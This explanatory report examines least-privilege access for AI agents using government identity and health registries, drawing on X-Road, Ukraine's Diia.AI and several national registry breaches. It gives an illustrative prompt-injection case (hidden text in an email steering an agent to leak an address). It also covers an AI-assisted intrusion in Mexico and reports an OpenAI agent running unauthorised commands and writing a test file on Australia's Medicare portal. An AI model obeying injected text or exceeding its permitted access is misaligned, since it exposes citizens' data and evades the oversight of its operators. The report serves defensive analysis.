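# Least Privilege and Access Limits for AI Agents in Government Identity and Health Registries

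## What is a government registry, and what changes when an AI agent uses it?

A government registry is an official database of people that other public services rely on, such as a population, identity, tax or health register. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools or other systems to finish a task. Since 2025, governments have begun connecting agents to registries, so that a citizen can request a certificate in a chat window or an official can pass part of a case to an agent. Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program or person gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Registries already apply this rule, unevenly, to officials and conventional software. How well it carries over to agents depends on how registries respond to queries.

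### What registries hold and how other offices query them

Estonia is a useful example because its law and technical documents are public. Under the Riigikogu's *Population Register Act* (2024), in the version in force at the end of that year, the population register records each person's name, sex, date and place of birth, citizenship, residence, contact details and marital status. It also records parents, spouse and children, custody and guardianship, any restriction on legal capacity, education, and self-reported ethnic nationality and mother tongue. The same register holds data on the identity documents, birth certificates and court decisions that support these entries. Other countries may keep a separate identity registry for documents, often with photographs or fingerprints. Health registries vary more, but they typically contain diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations and insurance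 claims. A leak from a health registry is hard to repair because people cannot change their past diagnoses.

The Act also requires officials to presume that data in the register are correct and to rely on them when carrying out public duties. A false entry therefore has the same effect as a true one in every office that consults it, until someone notices and corrects it.

A personal number links the registers. The population register's software forms a number for each person from sex and date of birth, and the law forbids giving one number to two people or two numbers to one person. A hospital assigns it to a newborn, and the police may assign it to a foreigner along with a residence permit. Other registers store the same number with their own records. Anto Veldre, an analyst writing for the state's information system authority, explains in *Introduction of X-tee* (2016) that people know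 each other by face and voice, but a computer needs a number. With it, a single request can gather data about one person from several databases. Veldre mentions queries that span 37 databases, and counts the query a police officer makes when writing a speeding ticket among these complex requests.

Estonia has tried to avoid central government databases since 1996, when national television showed an illegal database in which a hacker had combined home addresses, the prime minister's debts and other private data. Each office keeps its own database, and a data exchange layer carries queries between them. The software is called X-Road, and Estonians call their national installation X-tee.

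To show how an office connects to X-Road, Veldre uses the example of a municipality that wants to return stray pets to their owners. The municipality first signs a contract with the information system authority. It then makes an agreement with the pet register, including an estimate of its daily requests, and another with the population register, which requires proof that it needs the personal data for a public task. Finally, it installs a security server, the gateway computer that signs, encrypts and forwards its messages. A clerk can then enter a dog's microchip number, get the owner from the pet register and get the owner's address from the population register. The clerk cannot ask for every black cat on a given street, because X-Road members may only send requests that fit ready-made templates. The servers log the exchanges so that the records can later serve as evidence.

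Under the software's architecture specification, X-Road (2015), data pass directly from one organisation to another, and the organisation that owns the data controls who may use each service. X-Road itself checks only organisations. The asking agency's own system checks the user and passes the user's identity along with the request. Under the companion security specification, X-Road (2019), publishing a service on the network gives no other member access to it. The registry therefore has good control over which agencies may ask, but it depends on the asking agency to know who made a request, or whether a person made it at all.

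The National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer* (2026) reports that the Estonian installation carried 374.9 million queries among 1,000 organisations in July 2026, an average of about 140 a second. Of those organisations, 251 were government bodies. According to e-Estonia's *X-road*, a page on the state's showcase site, the police can get information from the health system, the tax authority and the business registry, and those bodies can get information from the police.

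### The terms, in one clerk's case

Authentication means establishing who is asking. In the pet case, the clerk proves her identity with her national ID card, and the municipality's gateway proves its own with a certificate. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. For example, the population register may let the municipality fetch a pet owner's address but not the owner's custody records.

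A token is a piece of data that a program presents to a system as proof of permission. In many web systems, the clerk's software would receive a token when she logs in and attach it to each lookup, so she doesn't have to log in again every time. A thief who copies the token may be able to make the same lookups. A permission's scope is its stated limits: whose records, which fields, which actions, what purpose, how long, and how many. In the dog example, a tight scope would allow one read of one registered owner's address and telephone number within the next ten minutes.

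Real scopes are usually looser than that. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide by a US working group of officials and industry staff, criticises OAuth, the protocol behind "Sign in with Google" and most modern logins, for this. According to the guide, a typical OAuth permission amounts to "read data" when the task calls for only one department's budget reports from the last 90 days. The principle of least privilege would correct this. X-Road's security specification adopts it, limiting access to what is "necessary for the legitimate and intended purpose". For the clerk, that means pet owners' contact details and nothing about their marriages.

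Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent mistakes for instructions. Suppose the municipality gives its strays desk an AI agent that reads incoming mail. A man writes to report a found dog and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up a certain woman's address and include it in the reply. If the agent complies, authentication and authorization will both have worked, since the municipality is allowed to look up addresses, but the woman's address will have gone to someone she may be hiding from.

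### Who sent the agent

An agent can reach a registry in three quite different situations, and the same safeguard can be strong in one and useless in another.

An agency may run its own agent to help an official. The agency picks the model, issues the login, decides which systems the agent can reach and can switch it off. The registry receives requests from an organisation it already has an agreement with. Ukraine took a step in this direction in June 2026. According to *ИИ будет помогать администраторам ЦПАУ предоставлять услуги и повышать уровень знаний* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the government permitted AI on the platform of the Diia Centres, where citizens get services in person, to automate part of the staff's work. The risks here are internal: a login that gives the agent too much access, or a case file that contains an injected instruction.

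In the second situation, a citizen chooses an outside agent, probably run by a private company, to act with the citizen's rights. The agency has to find out whether the citizen sent the agent and what the citizen has allowed it to do. If the citizen hands over a password, the portal cannot distinguish the agent from the citizen, and the agent can do everything the citizen can. To address this, Estonia plans for agents to have their own identities.

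The evidence suggests that AI agents seldom use government registries today. Vota (2026), in *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, describes a study in which Luke Jordan, Tiago Peixoto and Manuel Ramos-Maqueda tested four AI models on 20 public services in 166 countries and then had agents try to get a birth certificate. The test stopped at the login page. The study scored both how well the models explained a service and how easily an agent could get to it. The first score was higher in all 166 countries, and the average gap was 2.37 points out of ten. In 84 percent of the country-and-model pairs, the score for machine-readable access (an interface meant for programs, such as X-Road) was zero. Vota also cites a catalogue by Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan of 84 AI-linked surges in demand on government services. In 87 percent of them, people had a chatbot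 write the text and then clicked through the portal by hand. Vota expects the manual clicking to be temporary and thinks citizens will not long tolerate an agent that stops at the login. This is one commentator's forecast, though a plausible one. The testers think that friction at login and payment may be serving its purpose.

Third, an agent may try to use a registry without permission. It may belong to an attacker, or it may have reached the registry while pursuing an unrelated task, as an OpenAI agent did at Australia's Medicare statistics portal in 2026. The registry has no agreement with the agent's operator, and there is no citizen whose wishes could set the agent's limits. Scopes and mandates (machine-readable records of who lets whom do what, and until when) bind only agents that use the authorized route, so the registry has to close every other route and detect unauthorized access.

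### What differs from ordinary software

Conventional software that queries a registry does what a programmer wrote. Veldre explains that people using X-Road generally do not compose requests by hand; the agency's developers build particular requests into its information system. An auditor can read the code and list them. An AI agent chooses its requests as it works. It receives a goal, decides which lookup might help, reads the result and decides on the next. X-Road's templates still prevent the agent from inventing a new form of request, but they don't control whose number it enters, the order of its requests or its reasons for making them.

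That matters because many registry permissions have to be wide. The owner of a stray dog could be anyone, so the municipality's agreement has to cover everyone's address. The clerk looks up only dog owners out of habit, lack of time, professional duty and fear of being caught. The access rules contain none of these restraints, and an agent doesn't have them. It can use rights that a human account holder leaves unused for years. ATARC finds that agents typically inherit broad rights, up to full administrator access to a database when the job needs one table. Whoever sets up the agent can fix this by giving it a narrower login. It is harder to narrow access when no one knows in advance whose record a task will need.

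Agents make requests so quickly that small excesses of access become large ones. ATARC estimates that 1,000 agents can generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, 148 times as many as human users. The exact multiple deserves some doubt because several contributors to ATARC's guide work for companies that sell identity products, but agents do generate more events than people. Estonia has about 1.4 million residents. A program making one address lookup a second would get through all of them in little over two weeks, and would add less than one percent to the traffic X-Road carried in July 2026. Nobody would notice this in the national total, but a count for each account would show it within the hour, provided that the agent has its own account and does not share one with other users.

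Agents also differ in how they handle untrusted text. Ordinary registry software stores or displays a citizen's letter as data, so nothing written in it can change which queries the program sends. An agent receives both the letter and the official's instruction as text, and the model has to work out which to follow. Registry work involves a lot of text written by strangers, including applications, complaints, medical reports, scanned attachments, and even the free-text fields of the registers themselves. Each of these differences is manageable alone, but together they mean that a carefully worded letter could steer a fast program that holds all of an office's access.

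### What is in service in late 2026

Deployments differ most in what the agent can do to a record. Some agents only answer questions about services, others read personal records, and a third group could submit changes to them. If an agent wrongly reads a record, it exposes someone's personal data, and the exposure is permanent if the data spread. A wrongful change can deprive a person of a benefit or legal status, because other offices must presume the entry is correct.

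Ukraine has publicly gone furthest in giving an AI agent access to government registries. Its agent, Diia.AI, works within Diia, the state's portal and mobile app for public services. When it launched in autumn 2025, the President's office said it would help citizens find services and check data in state registers, and that the first service it could deliver was an income certificate. According to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, users log in to the portal before typing a request and can ask the assistant to check data on property or a business. The agent came to the app in May 2026. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three functions in the app: a residence certificate for an adult, one for a child, and notices of traffic fines with a payment link.

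All of these functions only read registry data. A certificate restates what a register already holds, and for fines the agent supplies a link through which the citizen pays. The ministry has described no function that alters a register entry, and it still calls the service an open beta. Diia.AI also falls between the first two situations, since the state runs the agent but the agent works for the citizen who has logged in. This combination is comparatively safe because the agency controls the software and a deceived agent should reach only one family's records, as long as the systems behind the chat enforce that limit and do not leave it to the model. The ministry also says that personal data stay within Diia's secured perimeter and do not enter the public version of Gemini, the Google model that the service uses. That assurance covers where the data go, but not how much of a person's file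 the model can reach during a conversation.

In its first months, the agent mostly gave advice. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it, but just over 6,000 certificates had been issued through the chat, about one for every 33 users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). Use rose sharply with the mobile app. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) cites the ministry's own figure of 3 million people using the mobile agent for documents and fines in its first month.

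There is less evidence from other countries. The launch message that UNN published listed Estonia, Singapore and Great Britain as countries with working AI assistants, but claimed that only Ukraine had a national agent that provides services. By that account, assistants in the other three countries still only answered questions in 2025, though Ukraine had an obvious interest in a favorable comparison. In the United States, ATARC places most federal agents at the middle levels of its autonomy scale, where the agent handles tasks and a human reviews major decisions. ATARC's examples of agents in public service come from Diia.AI, electricity grid operators and the Brazilian state of Goiás, which cut its review of innovation projects from a year to a week. The Goiás system assesses project proposals, which is a very different task from editing a population register.

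Ukraine plans to expand what the agent does. In an official's example quoted by RBC-Ukraine, a user writes that she has had a baby, and the agent lists the paperwork and offers to apply on her behalf for the state's package for newborns. The Diia app would also check register data, such as student status or membership of a benefit category, and propose services to people who had not asked for them. The first of these services is due by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). Today a citizen's request determines which record the agent needs. Without a request, the app would have to read records to find out who qualifies for a service, possibly those of all 24 million Diia users.

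## How have national registries been breached?

Registries leaked personal data long before anyone connected an AI agent to one. In several of the best-documented breaches, someone got in without breaking through the registry's defences, either by using a login that an agency had issued for a legitimate job or by posing as the person the record was about. The harm depended mostly on how many records that access could reach and how soon anyone checked the logs. An AI agent using an official's login can reach the same records as the official, so these cases help show which limits matter.

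### Valid logins used for the wrong purpose

The theft of Dutch coronavirus data is unusually well documented, because a privacy regulator, the health minister and two courts all dealt with it. In 2020 the Netherlands' 25 municipal health services, known as GGDs, had to provide testing and contact tracing for the whole country at short notice. They took on large numbers of temporary workers, many through call centres. According to the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, more than 26,000 people worked on testing and vaccination and more than 20,000 on contact tracing. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the later litigation, *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case*, some 35,000 staff could access the data.

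These workers used two systems. CoronIT held test results and appointments for tests and vaccinations. HPZone, which had a lighter version called HPZone Lite, held the contact tracers' files. In January 2021 a journalist at the broadcaster RTL reported that staff were selling people's details online. In a letter to parliament nine days after the first reports, the health minister said sellers were offering whole datasets from HPZone and the details of individuals from CoronIT (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2021).

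One seller worked for the call centre that handled test appointments and had a valid username and password, according to the district court judgment against him (Rechtbank Midden-Nederland, 2021). From November 2020 he looked up celebrities, strangers and the sister of an acquaintance, and photographed the screen or typed the details into a spreadsheet. He took the data of 98 people and posted 230 advertisements offering to sell anyone's private details. On 6 January 2021 a customer sent him a name at 16:18. At 16:25 his account opened a file under that surname, then 32 more files with the same surname. On another day, when he was not scheduled to work, he logged in and photographed files.

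He completed only one sale, for €50 in bitcoin, but he also shared the partly blacked-out details of a crime journalist who was under serious threat. The number of records taken is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and a daily limit high enough for call-centre work would have allowed most of these lookups.

CoronIT had recorded everything, but the inquiry began only after RTL's report. The GGD's information manager then searched the logs for anyone who had opened the files of two victims. Two accounts had opened both victims' files, and they belonged to workers at the same call centre.

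His lawyer argued that he could not have broken into a system to which his job gave him free access. The court disagreed, treating a password as a key that becomes a false key when its holder uses it outside the purpose for which he received it. The GGD had authorised him to open only the records of people he dealt with on the phone lines. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and had most likely taken the privacy training. The court sentenced him to ten months in prison, five of them suspended. The limit on his access was legally binding, but CoronIT did not enforce it. A prison sentence may deter other call-centre workers, but the system itself would have to enforce the limit on an AI agent.

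CoronIT's staff roles did limit which fields a worker could see, but not whose records. According to the minister, staff who booked vaccinations could see test data because they might need it to decide whether someone could have the injection. Staff who booked tests could see that a vaccination appointment existed but not its details.

The contact tracers' access was narrower in principle, since a tracer hired through a call centre could see only the region the call centre had assigned them to. When a tracer changed region, the call centre had to ask the old region to withdraw access. The two regional services that the privacy regulator examined said they did not always hear about such moves. After the theft, both found staff with permissions they did not need or no longer needed, according to the regulator's closing letter, *Eindbrief onderzoek beveiliging persoonsgegevens GGD GHOR en GGD'en*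 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). HPZone also had a print and export function that could produce large files. The GGDs had used it to divide up work and analyse outbreaks, and in the rush to expand they had left it open to many staff. All three systems required a second login factor when the regulator inspected them, but a second factor does not stop misuse by people who are entitled to log in.

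Official accounts differ on how often the logs were checked. The minister wrote that the GGDs routinely checked samples and had dismissed about 30 people as a result. The regulator found that nobody had checked the logs regularly before January 2021. GGD GHOR, the umbrella association of the health services, had looked at CoronIT's logs only after an incident or complaint, and the regulator could not establish whether anyone had looked at HPZone's. The regulator's account deserves more weight because the regulator carried out its own inspections, while the minister was passing on what the GGDs had told him.

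The regulator also had an earlier chance to act. In September 2020, Dutch television reported that staff on the testing line could open files they had no reason to see. The same month, in response to the regulator's questions about an earlier leak, GGD GHOR said automated log checks would begin before the end of the year. The regulator closed that case based on this promise. GGD GHOR did not have the checks running in January 2021, missed a new deadline in March and still did not have them running in June.

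Even a simple count of files opened might have caught one of the other offenders. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported on the prosecution of a temporary worker who was hired to book tests and copied hundreds of people's records to a laptop to defraud them. The worker opened 399 files on one day in August. That is about one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour shift, which is hard to reconcile with booking appointments by telephone.

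The number of victims is still in dispute. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hijink (SP)* (2021), a set of written answers to a member of parliament, the minister reported about 1,250 confirmed victims and said that police had arrested seven suspects. RTL had reported thousands or even tens of thousands of victims. It refused on journalistic grounds to share its files and later said that it had deleted them, so nobody could check its claim. The official figure is a minimum because it counts only people whose names the police found in suspects' possession.

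The GGDs then restricted HPZone's export function to two roles and HPZone Lite's to one, and switched off the printing of appointment lists in CoronIT. CoronIT stopped accepting searches by surname alone, or by surname with only a sex or a date of birth. HPZone's suppliers could not add the same restriction, so its search results showed fewer details instead. A security team began checking the logs by hand every day. The defendants in a civil case that ended in 2026 said they had replaced both systems.

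That civil case sought to hold the state and the GGDs liable to all 6.5 million people in the systems. The court dismissed the remaining claims on 9 June 2026, according to the Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Proces-verbaal van de mondelinge uitspraak van 9 juni 2026* (2026). It had already ruled that fear of misuse does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. People whose data had demonstrably been stolen were offered payment, and most accepted. An agency therefore risks little in court for excessive access that nobody has yet abused, so the pressure to narrow that access has to come from regulators or the agency itself.

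Someone breached RENAPER, the Argentine registry that holds the identity records behind the country's ID cards, through a login that belonged to another institution. In October 2021, an anonymous Twitter account published the details of 44 well-known Argentinians, including President Alberto Fernández and the footballer Lionel Messi. The next day, according to The Record's *Hacker steals government ID database for Argentina's entire population* (2021), the person behind the account offered on a hacking forum to look up any Argentinian. The interior ministry said that someone had used a remote-access account assigned to the health ministry to query the registry for 19 photos.

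According to Biometric Update's *Potentially devastating digital ID hack in Argentina could have many ripples*, the government admitted that misuse but denied that anyone had compromised the registry's database. The 19 photo queries do not by themselves account for the 44 published profiles, which in turn do not prove that anyone copied the entire population's records. The registry appears to have learned of the queries from Twitter. Any resident may become a patient, so the health ministry's permission would naturally be as wide as the municipality's in the stray-dog example. As on X-tee, the registry relied on the organisation sending a query to know which person had made it.

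Sellers also traded logins to Aadhaar, India's identity database, which covered more than a billion people by 2018. In January of that year *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, reported that one of its journalists had paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees, about $8, and received a working login within minutes. The login gave access to a portal where anyone could enter a valid Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, telephone number and email address. The newspaper suspected that the trade had been going on for about six months and involved village service centre operators who had once helped people enrol.

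The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, denied a breach. It said that someone had misused a search tool meant for officials who handle complaints, and that fingerprints and iris scans were safe. It also filed a police complaint naming the journalist. Indian press reports later said that the authority had withdrawn search rights from about 5,000 officials and begun requiring the fingerprint of the person whose record was being looked up. This rule makes a stolen or purchased login much less useful, because whoever holds it also needs the cooperation of each person whose record they want to see.

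### Estonia's photos, taken one at a time

The Estonian breach of 2021 is harder to blame on wide permissions. Estonians could use a state web service to download the photo from their own identity documents. The service was designed to release a photo only after checks in five subsystems, but one application did not properly check whether a query was valid. That application was run by the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency responsible for X-tee. An attacker who knew a person's name and personal code could forge a digital certificate in that person's name, and the service would release the photo as if that person had asked. Names and codes were easy to find in the land and commercial registers.

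The attacker took 286,438 photos in this way, about one for every five residents, according to RIA's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* (2021). Each request was for a single photo and appeared to come from the person in it. A registry can hardly grant a narrower permission than access to one's own photo. Authorization worked, in that each supposed owner could reach only one record, but authentication failed in the same way for anyone whose name and code the attacker could find.

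SK ID Solutions, the company that issues certificates for Estonian identity cards, gave RIA the first warning on 16 July, when it reported an unusual number of queries. RIA found the mass download five days later, using additional monitoring, and closed the service. It gave the police a suspected internet address on 22 July. The next day, the police arrested a man in Tallinn and RIA reopened the repaired service. The flaw had existed for several years. In a second statement, RIA (2021) said it was in one of the agency's old services, and its director general apologised that the agency had not found it earlier.

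Limiting downloads per internet address would have done little. The attacker spread the downloads over 9,000 Estonian and foreign addresses using a network of infected computers, according to ERR News' *Hacker downloads close to 300,000 personal ID photos*. That averages 32 photos an address, about what a busy office or shared connection might produce. A limit on total downloads from the service would have worked better, because the number of people who want a copy of their own document photo is presumably small and fairly steady from day to day.

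Estonians can also use a state application, the data tracker, to see who has requested their data from various databases. It probably would have helped little here, because the forged requests were made in the victims' own names, and few people would be alarmed by a record of themselves looking up their own photo. The same problem arises with any agent that logs in with a citizen's password.

Estonia's practice of keeping each kind of data with a different authority limited the damage. The attacker got photos to match names and codes, but nothing else from the identity documents. RIA told victims they did not need new documents, because nobody can log in to a state service or sign anything with only a photo, a name and a code. At worst, it said, a criminal could make a crude forged document or a fake social media account. RIA was judging the consequences of its own mistake, but police found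 the photos in the suspect's possession and at the time had no sign that the suspect had passed them on.

### Copying a clinical database in bulk

In 2018, attackers copied the personal particulars of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. A separate company, IHiS, ran SingHealth's computer systems. The attackers also took details of the medicines dispensed to about 160,000 of the patients, and they repeatedly searched for the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. According to the public version of the report by the government's committee of inquiry, they had entered the network by August 2017 and copied the records between 27 June and 4 July 2018, at an average of nearly 190,000 patients a day.

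In findings reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2019), the committee commended several IHiS administrators for noticing unauthorised logins to the servers through which staff reached the patient records, suspicious attempts to log in to the database, software that should not have been there and strange queries. However, the responsible minister told parliament that some of the staff in charge of responding to security incidents had failed to act even when the signs were clear (MDDI, *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack*, 2019). The minister also conceded that SingHealth's managers had no independent view of the risks and relied entirely on IHiS.

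The Dutch regulator had found similar confusion among 25 health services, their umbrella association, at least six call centres and similar partners, several temping agencies and the software suppliers. They had not settled who should withdraw permissions or read the logs. An AI agent adds at least one more company to the arrangement, so someone has to be made responsible for alerts before the agent goes into service.

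The committee concluded that the theft was not inevitable and that IHiS could have fixed many of the technical weaknesses beforehand. It also judged that the attackers were skilled and well resourced, of a type usually linked to a state. They re-entered the network after administrators had detected them. Narrow permissions slow such attackers and reduce how much they can steal, but an intruder who takes over administrators' accounts can often obtain wider permissions.

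Singapore accepted all 16 of the committee's recommendations. Its privacy regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, the highest penalties it had ever imposed. The government stopped introducing new systems for two weeks while it checked the existing ones. It also ordered operators of critical systems to remove unnecessary connections and install gateways that let data flow in only one direction. The health ministry added monitoring of activity in the database itself, according to the MOH's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack*. This was the most relevant change, because an unusual query is visible at the database whichever account sent it. SingHealth tried to contact 2.16 million patients, more than the attack had affected, and could not reach 2.9 percent of them, or roughly 63,000 people.

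Hackers posted documents from Morocco's National Social Security Fund, including salary details, on Telegram in April 2025. By press counts of the files, the leak affected nearly two million employees of about 500,000 companies. The fund said that the attackers had bypassed its security systems and that many of the circulating documents were false, inaccurate or incomplete. It did not say whose access they had used, so it is difficult to tell which control failed. Salary data carry a different risk from identity data because colleagues, employers and relatives can use them without technical skill.

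### A copy outside the usual controls

The US Social Security Administration's Numident file holds information from applications for Social Security numbers, including names, dates and places of birth, citizenship and parents' names. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint about the file. He alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, had copied its records on more than 300 million people to a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The agency replied that it stored the data in a secure environment walled off from the internet and knew of no compromise.

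Borges complained of a loss of control over the data and did not allege that an outsider had stolen it. A registry's access rules and logs cover only its own database, so they do not restrict or record who reads a full copy. HPZone's export button created the same problem on a smaller scale. The GGDs could find out who had opened a file in CoronIT, but they had no log of who read an exported spreadsheet after it left the building.

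Least privilege would have helped only if it had bound senior officials, who, by Borges's account, backed the staff who wanted the copy. A rule that a manager can waive on request protects a registry against junior staff and outsiders, but much less against a political decision to move the data. The question of whether to copy a registry will come up again with agents, because a full copy in a cloud environment is a convenient way to give an agent fast access to everything it might need.

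### Attackers who use AI

In 2018 or 2021, anyone with a grudge or a buyer for the data could misuse a login, but breaking into several agencies at once took a team, or at least a lot of skill and time. AI may be making such break-ins easier, although the evidence so far comes largely from security companies.

The best-known breach was in Mexico. In February 2026 the Israeli security firm Gambit Security reported that an unidentified attacker had used commercial AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, to break into several government bodies there from December 2025 onwards. The firm said the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including material relating to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter and civil registry files. Anthropic said it had investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts involved.

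Some of the named bodies rejected the account. The National Electoral Institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The figure of 195 million comes only from Gambit Security, which had a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure can't be a count of living taxpayers. It could include companies, dead people or duplicate entries, or it could be wrong. The use of AI is better supported than the size of the theft, because Anthropic acted on it.

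If the firm's description is broadly right, AI reduced the labour the attack required. The weaknesses were ordinary ones that the agencies could have repaired. Registries therefore mainly need to make their existing defences faster, rather than build special ones against attackers with AI. Estonia took five days to close its photo service after the first warning. That delay was tolerable when one man was downloading photos at random, but would be much less so against software that can try every other service on the same network in the meantime. An AI agent may also break in without an attacker directing it, as happened at Australia's Medicare statistics portal in 2026.

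### Which control would have helped

Least privilege would have made the largest difference in the Dutch, Argentinian and Indian cases, where a valid login gave access to far more people's records than its holder had any reason to look up. Linking each lookup to a real case limits whose files a dishonest user can open, which protects the crime journalist and the celebrity. But the Dutch worker could still have photographed and sold the files of people who had phoned the testing line.

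Narrower permissions would have done nothing in Estonia, where each permission was already as small as it could be and the attacker collected hundreds of thousands of them. In Singapore they would have helped less than an alert that someone was required to answer. For each breach, the table lists the control that would probably have reduced it most. These judgments can't be tested, and they are weakest for Morocco and Mexico, where the least is publicly known.

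| Breach | Whose access | Records affected | Control that would have reduced it | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Aadhaar (2018) | Logins that sellers passed on | Any of more than a billion holders within reach; number viewed unknown | Link to a real case, such as the holder's fingerprint | Misuse while the holder is present |
| Singapore, SingHealth (2018) | Intruders inside the network | About 1.5 million patients (government figure) | Alert on bulk queries, with someone obliged to act | Small, targeted lookups, such as the prime minister's file |
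| Netherlands, GGDs (2020–21) | Staff's own valid logins | About 1,250 confirmed; RTL reported far more | Link to a real case in CoronIT; limit on copying in HPZone | Theft of real callers' data |
| Estonia, identity photos (2021) | Forged certificates in citizens' names | 286,438 photos (government figure) | Quota and alert for the whole service; least privilege would not have helped | A slow download below the quota |
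| Argentina, RENAPER (2021) | A health ministry account | 44 profiles published; the hacker claimed access to everyone | Fewer records reachable, through a link to a real patient | Lookups of real patients |
| Morocco, social security fund (2025) | Not established | Nearly two million employees (press count of the leaked files) | Probably a limit on copying | Unclear while the route is unknown |
| United States, Numident (2025) | Staff with official backing | More than 300 million people in the copied file; no theft alleged | Limit on copying that senior officials cannot waive alone | A lawful decision to move the data |
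| Mexico, several agencies (2025–26) | Intruder using AI models | 195 million records (security firm's figure; some of the named bodies deny a breach) | Alert, together with prompt repair of known weaknesses | Whatever the intruder copies before anyone responds |

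## What happened when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal?

A person who wanted the data was behind each breach in the table. In June 2026, however, an AI agent entered an Australian government server without being told to, while looking for the answer to a question about medical spending. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had given it the question.

The server ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that produces reports on the use and cost of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The site publishes totals rather than patients' files, so this was not a breach of a registry. The incident matters for registries because Services Australia, which runs the site, also administers Medicare, and because the agent belonged to a company that had no permission to be there.

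### What the agent did

The fullest account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026 after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, draws a timeline from them and puts the intrusion at around 4 to 5 am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has given.

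An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that its model could send commands through the portal's public reporting page and have the server run them, without a private account or password. The page should have accepted only choices about a report.

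The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, adds that, according to OpenAI, the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

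The test file is the oddest detail, because looking up medicine spending doesn't require writing to the server. Creating a file and reading it back is a common way to check how much control one has, so the agent was probably exploring the server as well as collecting figures from it.

### Was it a break-in?

Albanese disclosed the incident in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). According to the official transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said the agent gained unauthorised access and opened both public and non-public files. He believed it had reached no personal information, and said the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of Services Australia's network. In the CNN report, he also said the agent had written files to the system and got around blocks to look in places it had no authority to access.

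OpenAI's public statement was milder. Its spokesperson said that during an internal evaluation the company's models had tried to look up answers and available statistics about Australia, and in doing so "took actions we did not intend". The spokesperson did not say what those actions were. OpenAI and the government agreed about the data, but for several days only the government described an intrusion.

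Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked the portal. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), published on 25 September, reported on old copies of the portal's code in a public web archive. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also a guest route that let any visitor in automatically, and the site's code sent people who wanted statistics to that route. The same code may have published the internal file names. The files that the agent reportedly wrote could have been chart images, which the portal had been saving to a temporary folder whenever someone requested a chart since at least 2018. A former chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said he could not see why an AI agent reading a website was getting so much attention.

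Martin's reading was reasonable given the evidence available that day, but the text of OpenAI's email, which came out later, contradicts the main part of it. A chart image is not a test file that the agent created and read back, and an open guest route does not explain how a visitor could get the server to carry out commands. Services Australia staff also confirmed the vulnerability. OpenAI had reason to play the incident down, so its more serious description is credible. Martin is probably still right that the agent reached the reporting interface through a guest route, since that fits OpenAI's remark that the agent needed no private account.

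The email also casts doubt on the Australian government's reassurances. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been compromised in any way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). As far as anyone has established, he was right that the agent had taken only aggregated statistics. But a server has been compromised if an outsider can run commands on it, even if the outsider does little with that access.

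### The 83 days before Australia knew

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion on 19 June. Some accounts give 84 days because they combine the American date of the intrusion with the Australian date of the email.

| Date (eastern Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
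| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

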